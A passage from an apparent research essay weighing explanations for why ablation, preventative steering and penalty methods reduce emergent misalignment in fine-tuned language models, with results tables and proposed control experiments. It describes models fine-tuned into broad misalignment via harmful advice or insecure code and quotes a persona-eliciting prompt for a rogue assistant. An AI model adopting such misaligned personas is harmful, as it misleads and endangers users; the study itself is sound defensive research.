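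This counts against a universal direction, but not against mediation in a particular fine-tune, because the model's own direction worked in both papers. It also limits what we can conclude from Nadaf's result. He drew his subspace from prompts in four domains, including code, but both of his training-time successes used advice datasets. The directions from those datasets resemble one another most, so his runs do not test the case in which the Olmo ablation failed.

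### Forming a trait and expressing it

Nadaf's generation-time experiment tests whether the subspace contributes to expressing misalignment, separately from whether it contributes to learning it. Other researchers had released a misaligned fine-tune of the same model. Nadaf left its weights unchanged and projected the subspace out as it generated answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction he estimates at 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace did not reduce misalignment.

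This result is much closer to the indirect effect in a finished model than the training-time result is, although the projection sets the component to zero rather than to M(d0). Taken at face value, it implies that the subspace accounts for about 10 of the 28 percentage points. Reading "misalignment fell to zero" as a statement about the finished model would overestimate the subspace's share nearly threefold.

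Taken at face value, the result could understate the direction's role. Nadaf points out that the projection may be weaker at generation time than during training, and that he cannot distinguish this from the behaviour being expressed by other routes. He edits three layers, so later layers can write the component back. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction at every layer of their medical model, misalignment fell to 3.1%, compared with 9.8% for the best band of layers. But fewer answers were coherent, so part of the extra drop may come from damage to the model.

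If the model has redundant components, removing the subspace could also understate its role, as removing single heads did in Singh and colleagues' networks. Che and Li therefore pair removal with a rescue test, in which they disrupt the model upstream, restore the feature downstream, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. A strong rescue would suggest that the subspace carries more than 36% of the expression.

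Even so, the gap between 36% and 100% remains. One would expect this gap if the subspace was essential early in training and other directions later took on part of its role. But the same numbers would also appear if training under the projection had left the model unable to play a reckless character at all.

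## The lost-capacity explanation

On the lost-capacity explanation, the unwanted trait disappeared because the ablated model could no longer learn or represent a wider class of things that included it.

The class could be large or small:

- General ability: the model knows less, reasons less well, or learns less from any data.
- The narrow task: the model never learned what the fine-tuning data directly taught.
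- Depicting bad characters: the model cannot write a villain's lines or imitate a reckless adviser, even when a user asks it to.

Researchers usually check for a loss of general ability, which is the easiest kind of lost capacity to rule out. A loss of the ability to depict bad characters fits the ablation results much better, and the usual checks are unlikely to detect it.

### The narrow-task collapse

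Before training, Nadaf set a limit on how much of the narrow task his ablated model could lose. Its adherence, meaning the share of on-topic answers that gave the reckless advice it was trained to give, had to stay within 5 percentage points of the ordinary model's. Adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The projection that prevented broad misalignment seems to have also prevented the model from learning the narrow task at all.

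The measure is weaker than it looks because it has no test questions of its own. Nadaf reused the answers from the misalignment evaluation and kept the coherent ones that dealt with the training subject. An answer counted as adherent if its alignment score was below 50. Broad misalignment depends on the same score for answers about other subjects. The projection raised the average alignment score by 59 points, and a rise of that size will push the rates of both adherence and broad misalignment towards zero, whether or not the model could still give reckless advice if asked. The number of qualifying answers also fell from 824 to 236, and in the extreme-sports run it was 5.

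As a benign control, Nadaf trained a model on good medical advice under the same projection, and its adherence was 1.000. For this model, an answer counted as adherent if its alignment score was 50 or more. The original model averaged 94 on the standard questions, so it would probably have passed without any training. The control therefore shows that the answers were harmless, but not that the model learned anything from the medical data.

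Other runs preserved the narrow behaviour, including the one with a random subspace removed (adherence 0.894), but alignment barely changed in those runs, so there was no reason to expect adherence to fall. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of each weight gradient that lay inside the subspace, misalignment fell to 11.5% and adherence to 0.507. None of his runs raised alignment substantially while preserving the narrow behaviour.

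This is why Nadaf calls the result capability-confounded. He also points out that being a reckless financial adviser is plausibly part of the same disposition as broad misalignment. If so, mediation and lost capacity both predict the collapse, so it does little to favour either explanation. Nadaf would have had evidence against lost capacity if the narrow task had survived.

### When the narrow task survives

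In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, with and without an "evil" vector added during training. They then tested each model on general questions and on held-out questions from its training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

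| Training data | General, no steering | General, steered | Own domain, no steering | Own domain, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

In the code result, broad misalignment almost vanished but the narrow behaviour stayed, a pattern missing from Nadaf's runs. The same judge scored both, so a general rise in alignment scores could not have produced this pattern. Drake and Eberstadt's ablated model is a similar case, since it kept most of its insecure coding.

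Neither case is much evidence about whether the model can still depict bad characters, because a model can write vulnerable code without playing anyone in particular. It is harder to give a person harmful legal advice without sounding like a bad adviser, and on the three advice datasets steering removed between two fifths and four fifths of the narrow behaviour. Either a lost ability to depict bad characters or a direction that carries both the broad trait and the narrow advice would produce this difference between code and advice. Each figure comes from a single run.

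Kaczér and colleagues also trained steered models on harmless tasks. These models did about as well as unsteered ones at learning to simplify algebra in which the operators' meanings were swapped. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the steered models scored 48.8% and the unsteered models 41.6%. Steering therefore doesn't stop a model from learning unfamiliar material from examples.

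The results were very different in reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and training rewards its successful attempts. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. I suspect the vector made the model's attempts so much worse that few were worth rewarding. A system prompt telling the model to be evil didn't cause this damage, so an evil persona is probably not the whole cause. An edit that doesn't harm learning in one kind of training can therefore severely harm it in another.

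### Why general benchmarks are a weak check

The most common check on capacity is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. If the score stays the same after the intervention, researchers often conclude that the model has kept its capabilities.

Tang and colleagues show how much this can miss. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination while adding a hallucination vector at different strengths. They then measured attack success on HarmBench, or how often each model produced the harmful content requested. Between strengths 0 and 3, attack success fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination, the trait the vector was supposed to control, stayed at 70% or above on every model.

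Steering hardly changed MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues report a change of at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, but the range they give for Llama, 58.0% to 62.9%, spans 4.9 points. Both figures can be right if the range combines the hallucination runs with those for sycophancy, the other trait they studied. On either figure, anyone who looked only at MMLU would have thought that steering had almost no side effects.

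The audit does not show that these models lost a capacity. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened their refusals, and steering may simply have prevented that. On another test, XSTest, the steered Qwen models still complied with roughly a quarter to two fifths of unsafe requests, so they could still comply. The results also come from single runs and have no confidence intervals. Still, they show that a model's MMLU score can barely change while its response to harmful requests changes greatly.

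This is not surprising, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without taking on any character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, whereas fine-tuning on data written in a malicious character left them almost unchanged. If a model can acquire a malicious character with little change in its MMLU score, it could probably also lose the ability to play one with little change in that score.

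Nadaf did not run a general capability test on his ablated model. Its average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, but this does not show that its capabilities were intact, because coherence can rise when a model has learned less. When Drake and Eberstadt penalized a model for moving its weights away from their starting values, coherence climbed from 59% to 99% as the penalty grew, while the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero.

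### What learning new facts excludes

The best reply to the lost-capacity explanation is an experiment where what the model should learn is quite separate from the unwanted trait. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Training on new facts also makes the model hallucinate more. They tested each fact with a new question and measured hallucination on a different set of prompts.

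The original model answered about 6% of the questions correctly, because some later events can be guessed from earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. With just enough preventative steering to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy was 79%, and the MMLU score did not fall. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also brought hallucination down to its original level, but accuracy dropped to 37%.

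The steered model therefore kept about 84% of the gain from training. This rules out a general failure to learn, at least for this edit and model. Chen and Arditi argue that a new fact and a hallucination are much alike for a model, since both require it to state something outside its prior knowledge. Steering did not remove the model's ability to state unfamiliar things, because the model could not have learned the facts without it.

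The experiment does not rule out that the model lost only the ability to make things up, since a model that could no longer invent answers could still learn true ones. The experiment also does not explain the missing 14 points, which could reflect a small loss of capacity or slower learning.

In a second, less reassuring experiment in the same post, Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering while training the model on its own answers. This training gave the model nothing new to learn and no push towards any trait, yet sycophancy and hallucination still fell from their original levels to about zero. There was no unwanted generalization to block, so the edit must have reduced something the model already did. The model may have lost a capacity, or its weights may have moved to offset the added vector.

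All of this evidence concerns steering, and ablation could have different side effects. Riché and colleagues tested both methods in experiments that pair an unwanted trait with an unrelated wanted one. In one, the model learns from dangerous extreme-sports advice translated into French. Ideally it learns to answer in French without becoming misaligned, and the researchers score the two separately. They object to using bad medical advice as the wanted behaviour, because a method that blocks every kind of generalization would then look like a success. Averaged over nine such experiments, the trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one was worse with concept ablation than with preventative steering. But even a model that fully learned to answer in French might have lost the ability to play a bad character.

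### Asking the model to play a villain

Researchers could test directly for lost capacity by asking the finished model, with the projection off, to write a villain's speech or an example of reckless advice for a course on spotting bad advisers. If it does this as well as the original model, it has kept the capacity, and its harmless answers to ordinary questions need another explanation. If it fails where a model trained under random ablation succeeds, it has lost the capacity, and the case for mediation is much weaker.

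Nadaf built a test close to this but did not run it on the ablated model. It has 120 prompts covering villain dialogue, explanations of malware and critiques of insecure code. For each, he measures how much higher a log-probability the model assigns to a capable in-character answer than to a refusal or derailed answer of the same length. A larger margin means the model is more ready to write the character.

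He did run it on a different intervention, which kept weight updates out of a subspace that earlier misaligned models had used. The margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas an equal constraint on a random subspace left it at 9.56. The corresponding margin for broad misalignment fell by only 0.54. The intervention seems to have caused a large loss of capacity and a small gain in safety, though the margins started at very different levels on the two sets of prompts. Both margins also share a flaw with the adherence measure. They rise when the model favours text by a bad author, so an edit that makes such text less likely will lower both.

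A better test would score how well the answer fulfils the request, using a separate judge that ignores alignment. It would also need the original model as a baseline, since safety training already makes models play villains poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a study of villain role-play, notes that alignment limits how faithfully models portray deceit, selfishness or cruelty. Refusals should be handled separately, because a model may decline a role that it could play well. The test could also include harmless but unusual characters, such as a grumpy lighthouse keeper. If the ablated model fails to play these too, the loss extends beyond bad characters.

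I would also run the test on the original model with the projection switched on. The projection may have left the model unable to represent a reckless adviser during training, so that training had nothing to strengthen. Once the projection was removed, the finished model would regain the ability and pass the test. The subspace would still have played a part in learning, but a much broader one than carrying this particular generalization, because every bad character would depend on it.

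The nearest published result comes from Riché and colleagues. They suppressed traits with inoculation adapters, small sets of extra weights that supply the unwanted trait during training and are then removed. Prompts that openly asked for the trait, such as one describing "a rogue assistant with no ethical constraints", could still bring it out, so suppressing a trait need not destroy the capacity for it. Such prompts also affected models trained only on safe data, though less, and they suspect that fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals. They report these results for inoculation methods and safe fine-tuning, but not for concept ablation.

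## The regularization explanation

Regularization is anything in training that favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. If the regularization explanation is right, any constraint that kept the model near its starting point, or favoured simpler changes, would have reduced broad generalization as ablation did.

A regularized model could still play a reckless adviser on request, unlike a model that has lost the capacity to do so. It would not have changed enough to play one unprompted.

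### Explicit and implicit regularization

The most direct way to keep a model near its starting point is to add a penalty to the loss. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training with those of the original model. Kaczér and colleagues write the penalized loss as

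L = L_CE(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

L_CE is the ordinary error on the training examples, θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the original weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It does not distinguish between kinds of change, so a new arithmetic rule and a malicious character are both penalized. Kaczér and colleagues also tested a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations, which also weights all directions equally.

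Implicit regularization favours some solutions over others without adding a penalty to the loss. Early stopping does this, and so does LoRA, because its small matrices cannot express every possible change to the weights. Training-time ablation might also regularize implicitly, because it disturbs the activations that later layers receive and blocks part of the gradient.

According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model becomes broadly misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned, because the broad solution needs smaller weight changes and is more stable. If so, a constraint that only favours small weight changes should favour the broad solution, and it could prevent emergent misalignment only if it were strong enough to stop the model learning much at all. A constraint on the model's outputs or activations avoids this problem, so that version of the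 regularization explanation is more plausible.

Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spreads after a little more training without the penalty. The penalty seems to keep the model away from the broad solution without making that solution harder to reach.

### How generic and targeted defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues judged each defence on whether it prevented emergent misalignment and what side effects it had. They wanted models to keep the narrow behaviour, even though it was harmful, because losing it would show that the defence had interfered with the task.

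| Defence | Prevents emergent misalignment | Learns harmless tasks well | Keeps narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Prompting the model to be evil during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random safe examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing in selected safe examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

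The KL result supports the regularization explanation, since a penalty that targets no particular direction prevented emergent misalignment. But the penalty also blocked the narrow behaviour, and the penalized models did poorly on the swapped-operator algebra, which steering had barely affected. If preventative steering worked only by keeping the model close to the original, it should have caused the same problems.

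The selected safe examples show that a defence can remove the broad misalignment and keep the narrow behaviour without editing any activations. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which several deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and filtered out refusals. This selection targets misalignment, so the method is not generic either, and random safe examples worked less well.

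### BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's BLOCK-EM explicitly penalizes a few chosen features. Researchers can therefore test this explanation by changing which features are penalized and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, then examined the output of its 20th layer (of 32) with a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 latents. They took the 500 latents whose activity had changed most and used steering tests to narrow these to 20. The set K⁺ contains the latents that rose during the harmful training, and K⁻ contains those that fell. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty:

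L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² for k in K⁺ + Σ max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² for k in K⁻ ]

L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. z_k is the activation of latent k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. The penalty is one-sided. If a latent in K⁺ has an original activation of 2.0, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and a fall to 1.5 adds nothing.

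In one respect, BLOCK-EM is closer than ablation to the comparison needed to support the mediation claim. Ablation sets a component to zero, even where a harmless model would use it. BLOCK-EM lets the model keep using each latent as it did before and resists only the change that harmful training would make. But it does this only on the training text, so the latents could still change on held-out prompts.

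Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 held-out prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge gave it 4 or 5 on a five-point severity scale. After ordinary training on financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting.

The same 20 latents, found using financial advice alone, were also applied to training in six domains. At a λ of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. These figures come from a single pass through the data, and misalignment gradually returned with longer training.

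The small drop in narrow-task performance is evidence that BLOCK-EM does not simply slow all learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison with KL regularization, which they tested on the same six domains at strengths up to 1, also supports this. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually lowered narrow-task performance more and raised training loss more than BLOCK-EM did. BLOCK-EM also did better when they counted incoherent answers as failures alongside misaligned ones.

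KL regularization is a rather weak baseline, though. In Kaczér and colleagues' version, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite, the penalty applies to the training data, so it discourages the model from raising the probability of the answers it is supposed to learn. Some loss on the narrow task is therefore almost inevitable. The comparison shows that BLOCK-EM does not simply reproduce the effect of a KL penalty, but a generic constraint inside the network might reduce narrow-task performance less than the KL penalty does.

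### Changing the features

A more direct test applies the BLOCK-EM penalty to different latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment.

This control may have constrained the model very little. Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, so 20 random ones may hardly respond to financial advice, and penalizing latents whose activations never change has no effect. The size of the penalty during training can't show whether this happened, because it stayed near zero even for the chosen latents as the model learned to avoid it.

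Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore provide better evidence with another control, the 20 latents whose activity had changed most. Training clearly moves these latents, so a penalty on them should constrain the model. This penalty reduced misalignment much less than the penalty on the final 20 latents, which had passed the steering tests. Part of the reduction may still be specific to misalignment, since they chose the final 20 from among the latents that had changed most, and the two sets may overlap.

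They also kept the chosen latents but randomly shuffled them between K⁺ and K⁻, and the penalty became much less effective. The penalty's direction therefore matters, and limiting movement along these latents in general is not enough. But shuffling also weakens the constraint, because for some latents the penalty now opposes a movement that training would not have made.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results fit the regularization explanation better. They built 15 sets of 20 to 100 latents, using different source models and selection rules. Sets of the same size performed about equally well, and larger sets tended to reduce both misalignment and narrow-task performance. The amount of constraint seems to have mattered more than the choice of latents. However, all the sets had been through steering tests, so the results show only that the latents that control misalignment are largely interchangeable.

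Concept ablation fine-tuning has similar controls. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues report that ablating directions selected by interpretation reduced misalignment more than ablating either random or top principal components. The top components account for most of the change in activation that fine-tuning produces, so ablating them should have worked best if only the amount of change removed mattered. The post gives no figures for this comparison, so ablating the top components could have achieved anywhere from almost none to most of the reduction achieved with the selected directions.

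### What a random control must match

A random control is informative only if it constrains the model about as much as the target does. Researchers usually match rank or norm, but neither ensures this.

Rank is the number of perpendicular directions removed. Let Q hold the k directions of a subspace in a d-dimensional activation space. The subspace's usage, meaning the share of squared activation length that it contains, is

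usage(Q) = average of ‖Qᵀh‖² / average of ‖h‖²

The expected usage of a random k-dimensional subspace is k/d. The squared length of h is divided among d perpendicular axes, so a randomly oriented axis contains 1/d of it on average, and k such axes contain k/d. In Nadaf's model, where d = 5,120, four random directions contain about 0.08% on average.

A subspace taken from the model's own activations may hold far more of their squared length than a random subspace of the same rank. At least one of Nadaf's axes met his 5% threshold for the median projection, while a random axis would typically reach about 1.4%. If, for illustration, the whole target subspace held 5% of the squared length, an ordinary random subspace of rank 4 would remove about one sixty-fourth as much. Matching the target subspace would take a rank of about 256.

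Nadaf acknowledges that his control does not separate the effect of ablating this particular direction from the effect of ablating "a direction the model measurably uses", and he did not run a usage-matched control. The control he ran removed so little activation that it might have had no effect whichever explanation is correct.

Matching norm makes sense for steering, because the length of the added vector determines how far the activation moves. It makes no difference for ablation, because the result of projecting out a vector depends only on the vector's orientation. Nadaf describes the random controls in Drake and Eberstadt's training-time ablations as matched on norm, so those controls leave the same question about usage open.

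Even equal usage may not mean an equal intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how models judge statements true or false, and measured ablations by how much of the difference between paired statements they removed. Suppose a component is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 removes the difference, whereas setting it to zero pushes it past the value for the false statement. If the two values were 1 and −1, setting the component to zero would remove the difference exactly. The paper used finished models, but the same arithmetic applies to activations during fine-tuning.

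One better control would ablate directions drawn at random from among the principal components of the model's ordinary activations, keeping only those whose usage on the training data matches that of the target direction. Researchers would need several such directions, since ablating any one of them might remove something important. They would also need to check that the control models still learned the narrow task, because a control that reduced misalignment only by damaging the model would not show that regularization was responsible.

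Another option is to apply the same extraction method to a different contrast. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did something similar in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which studies models that give up a correct answer after a user objects. Ablating their direction in the finished Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate of these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. They fitted a direction in the same way in a smaller model, but it failed their validation test, and ablating it had no clear effect. The comparison is weak because the estimated change in the smaller model was −2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1, which includes the −4.8 found in the larger model.

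Nadaf could run a stronger version within a single model, because he has already extracted subspaces for writing style and topic by the same method as the persona subspace, with the same rank and number of prompt pairs. None of the training runs he lists projected them out. If ablating the topic subspace left misalignment near 27%, that would be much better evidence than the random control provides.

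### A random constraint that had an effect

The random control did have an effect for Nadaf's weight constraint, which also made his model much less likely to play bad characters. Nadaf took eight directions in which three published misaligned models had tended to write to the residual stream, and removed them from the gradient of the matrices that write to it.

Without the constraint, 17.1% of the squared size of the update factors he measured lay in this subspace, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. The constraint reduced the share to 0.08%.

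The constraint lowered the log-probability margin for misaligned answers by 0.541. The same constraint on a random rank-8 subspace lowered it by 0.149, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.289. If these estimates are accurate, about 28% of the effect came from constraining the weights at all, and the remaining 0.392 came from the choice of subspace.

These figures are hard to interpret because the random subspace would normally contain about a hundredth as much of the update as the target did, yet constraining it had more than a quarter of the effect. If the generic effect grew in proportion to the amount of update blocked, a random constraint that blocked as much as the target constraint did would have had a far larger effect.

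More likely, much of the 0.149 is ordinary variation between training runs. Nadaf trained one model per condition, and the interval covers variation across questions, not across runs. The target's effect has the same weakness, and when he grouped answers by prompt, its p-value was 0.052. More seeds would help separate the generic effect from chance, but a usage-matched control would still be needed to estimate how much of the target's effect was generic.

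### Whether any heavily used direction would do

The random controls are strong evidence against the idea that any constraint would prevent emergent misalignment. They are little evidence for or against a narrower version of the explanation, in which the constraint must fall on directions that the model uses heavily, because removing 0.08% of the activation should change almost nothing under that version too.

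Two controls provide the best evidence against the narrower version: the latents that changed most and the top-ranked components in concept ablation fine-tuning. Both should constrain the model substantially, but they worked less well than the chosen features. However, these controls don't establish that the generic effect is zero, and they don't match the amount of activation removed.

The regularization explanation fits some results much better than others. It fits poorly with BLOCK-EM and with preventative steering on insecure code, because both nearly eliminated the broad misalignment with little loss of the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's ablated model looks more like one trained with a strong KL penalty, because it lost the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment.

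A usage-matched control would therefore be most valuable in his experiment. If misalignment stayed near 27% under the control, regularization would no longer plausibly explain the result. If the control lowered the rate to 10% without damaging the model, nearly two thirds of the reduction could be generic.

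## The slower-learning explanations: lower effective learning rate and weaker training fit

At some early points in fine-tuning, a model has learned the task but is barely misaligned. If ablation leaves the finished model in a similar state, that model will seem safer than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, regardless of what the removed direction represented.

A lower effective learning rate could produce the same held-out behaviour by moving the model only part of the way along the path of ordinary training. Weaker training fit could also produce it, regardless of what kept the model from learning the data.

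A lower effective learning rate and a weaker training fit often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A slow run can fit easy data almost perfectly because a fraction of the usual weight change is enough. A run can also take full-sized steps and still fit badly if the projection blocks the changes that would have helped most, as a strong KL penalty can.

### Step size under gradient descent and Adam

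Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights θ:

θ ← θ − ηg

Ablation shrinks some gradients because it removes the part along the ablated direction u before passing the rest back to earlier layers. Under plain gradient descent, smaller gradients would mean smaller steps, and halving every gradient would halve every step.

Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam or a close relative, which behaves differently. As Kingma and Ba describe in *Adam* (2014), the optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. After correcting both for having started at zero, it makes the update

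θ ← θ − α m / (√v + ε)

The developer sets the step size α. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. Halving every gradient halves m and divides v by four, so √v also halves and the ratio m/√v stays the same. On the first step, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so a gradient of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.01 both move the weight by almost exactly α.

*Unit Scaling* (2023) gives the exact conditions for this result, which are that ε is zero and the scaling factor stays constant throughout training. A nonzero ε hardly matters unless gradients are close to 10⁻⁸ in size, but a changing scaling factor can matter a great deal. Suppose both averages have settled and every gradient then halves. At the default settings, m adjusts within a few dozen steps, but v takes more than a thousand, so a hundred steps after the change, updates are still only about 52% as large as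 before.

Ablation can also slow Adam by making the gradients less consistent. Adam's steps shrink as m/√v approaches zero, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Kingma and Ba call this the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the gradient for one weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across batches. Once the averages settle, the ratio is about 1/√2, or 0.71. If ablation halves the mean but not the variation, the ratio falls to 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45, and the typical step shrinks by 37%. If it halves both, the step size stays the same. Ablating a misalignment direction could plausibly reduce the mean without reducing the variation, since harmful examples may all push the model the same way along that direction.

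Gradient size is therefore a poor guide to how fast a model is learning. It is better to measure how far the model has moved.

One measure of the effective learning rate is how much the weights change relative to their size. Normalization can make a network's output independent of the overall size of some weights, so only their relative change matters. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that several researchers therefore define the effective learning rate by relative change, often as η/‖ω‖², where η is the learning rate and ω is the weight vector. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), the effective learning rate fell over time in training with Adam without weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero). Weights grow less in a short fine-tuning run, so the effective learning rate probably falls less there.

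Distance in weights can mislead, because some large changes barely affect the model's answers. Researchers can also compare each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, on text unrelated to the task or the trait. If the ablated run has moved as far from the original model as the ordinary run on both measures, a lower effective learning rate is an unlikely explanation.

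### Misalignment that appears after the task

Slower training makes a model safer only if the unwanted trait forms later than the narrow skill. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for this order in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. For the open models, they saved checkpoints during a run of about 40 steps.

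They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one.

Only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both of their training runs. Three more were misaligned in one run. For each of these seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint where the gap between the insecure and secure versions was not significant. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%). In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, that checkpoint came at step 8.

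The 93% is probably a little too favourable, because a gap that isn't significant can still be real, and searching backwards from the end tends to pick a late checkpoint where the gap happened to be small. But in the plotted DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap stayed near zero until the model had learned 93.3% of the task, then grew sharply.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate 0.03 times the default. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Without any ablation, the model learned the narrow skill while avoiding most of the broad misalignment, which is the result researchers want from ablation.

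The timing was very different with bad medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoint came, on average, after 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss. No model was still safe at 90% of that fall. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about harm. Two of the insecure-code runs also became less truthful early. In one, the last safe checkpoint came when the model had learned 5.9% of the task.

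Slow learning is therefore a more plausible explanation for experiments on insecure code than on harmful advice. But it is unclear how far the timing carries over to other models, because the two consistently misaligned open models have 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, while most of the ablation experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion.

Stopping early can also leave a trait partly formed. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Under three such prompts, early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure control's 21% to 27%. Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its control. When told to be evil, it was misaligned 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. An ablated model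 that had merely learned slowly might also look safe on ordinary questions but become misaligned under a prompt like these.

### Two things learned at different speeds

A simple example shows why keeping the narrow task does not exclude slow learning. Suppose that after t steps at the normal rate, a model has learned these fractions of the narrow task and the broad trait:

narrow = 1 − exp(−0.5t)

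broad = 1 − exp(−0.02t)

After 100 steps of an ordinary run, the narrow task is at 1.00 and the broad trait is at 0.865. If an intervention cuts the learning rate to a tenth and does nothing else, the model moves as far in 100 steps as an ordinary run does in 10, leaving the narrow task at 0.993 and the broad trait at 0.181.

The slower model kept more than 99% of the narrow task and lost 79% of the broad trait, although no direction played any special part. The broad trait fell further because the model was still learning it when training stopped, whereas it had finished learning the narrow task long before. The resemblance to the GPT-4o figures is a coincidence of the chosen rates, but slower learning could also have produced those figures.

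This affects some of the better evidence for mediation. Compared with random ablation, Drake and Eberstadt's target ablation kept about 77% of the insecure coding in one seed and cut misalignment by about 76% across three seeds. In the example above, a run that had learned 77% of the narrow task would have only 0.057 of the broad trait, 93% below its value after 100 steps. A uniform slowdown could therefore easily produce a drop as large as the one they found. Their random control is evidence against a slowdown only if removing a random direction disturbs training about as much as removing the target.

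### Comparison at equal training fit

Researchers can test for slow learning by comparing the two runs when they have learned the narrow task equally well, instead of after equal numbers of steps. In the example, combining the two equations eliminates t:

broad = 1 − (1 − narrow)^0.04

The learning rate does not appear in this equation, so runs with different learning rates pass through the same pairs of values but take different numbers of steps to reach them.

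| Narrow task learned | Broad trait in an unmodified run |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 0.24 |

At a narrow fit of 0.999, the unmodified run shows 0.24 of the broad trait. If an ablated run shows only 0.02 at the same fit, it is not a slowed copy of the unmodified run, because a slowed copy at that level of the broad trait would have learned only 40% of the narrow task.

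To run this test on a real model, researchers would save checkpoints throughout an ordinary run and measure training fit and misalignment at each one. They would then compare the finished ablated model's misalignment with that of the ordinary checkpoint that fits the training data equally well. They would need several seeds, because the trait can appear at different times in two runs of the same model. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

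Training fit also needs a sensitive measure. Success on the narrow task often approaches its maximum early, after which small differences in score can hide large differences in training progress. In the example, a narrow score of 0.97 goes with a broad score of 0.13, while a narrow score that rounds to 1.00 could go with any broad score from about 0.19 upwards. Training loss is usually a better measure because it can keep falling after the success rate levels off.

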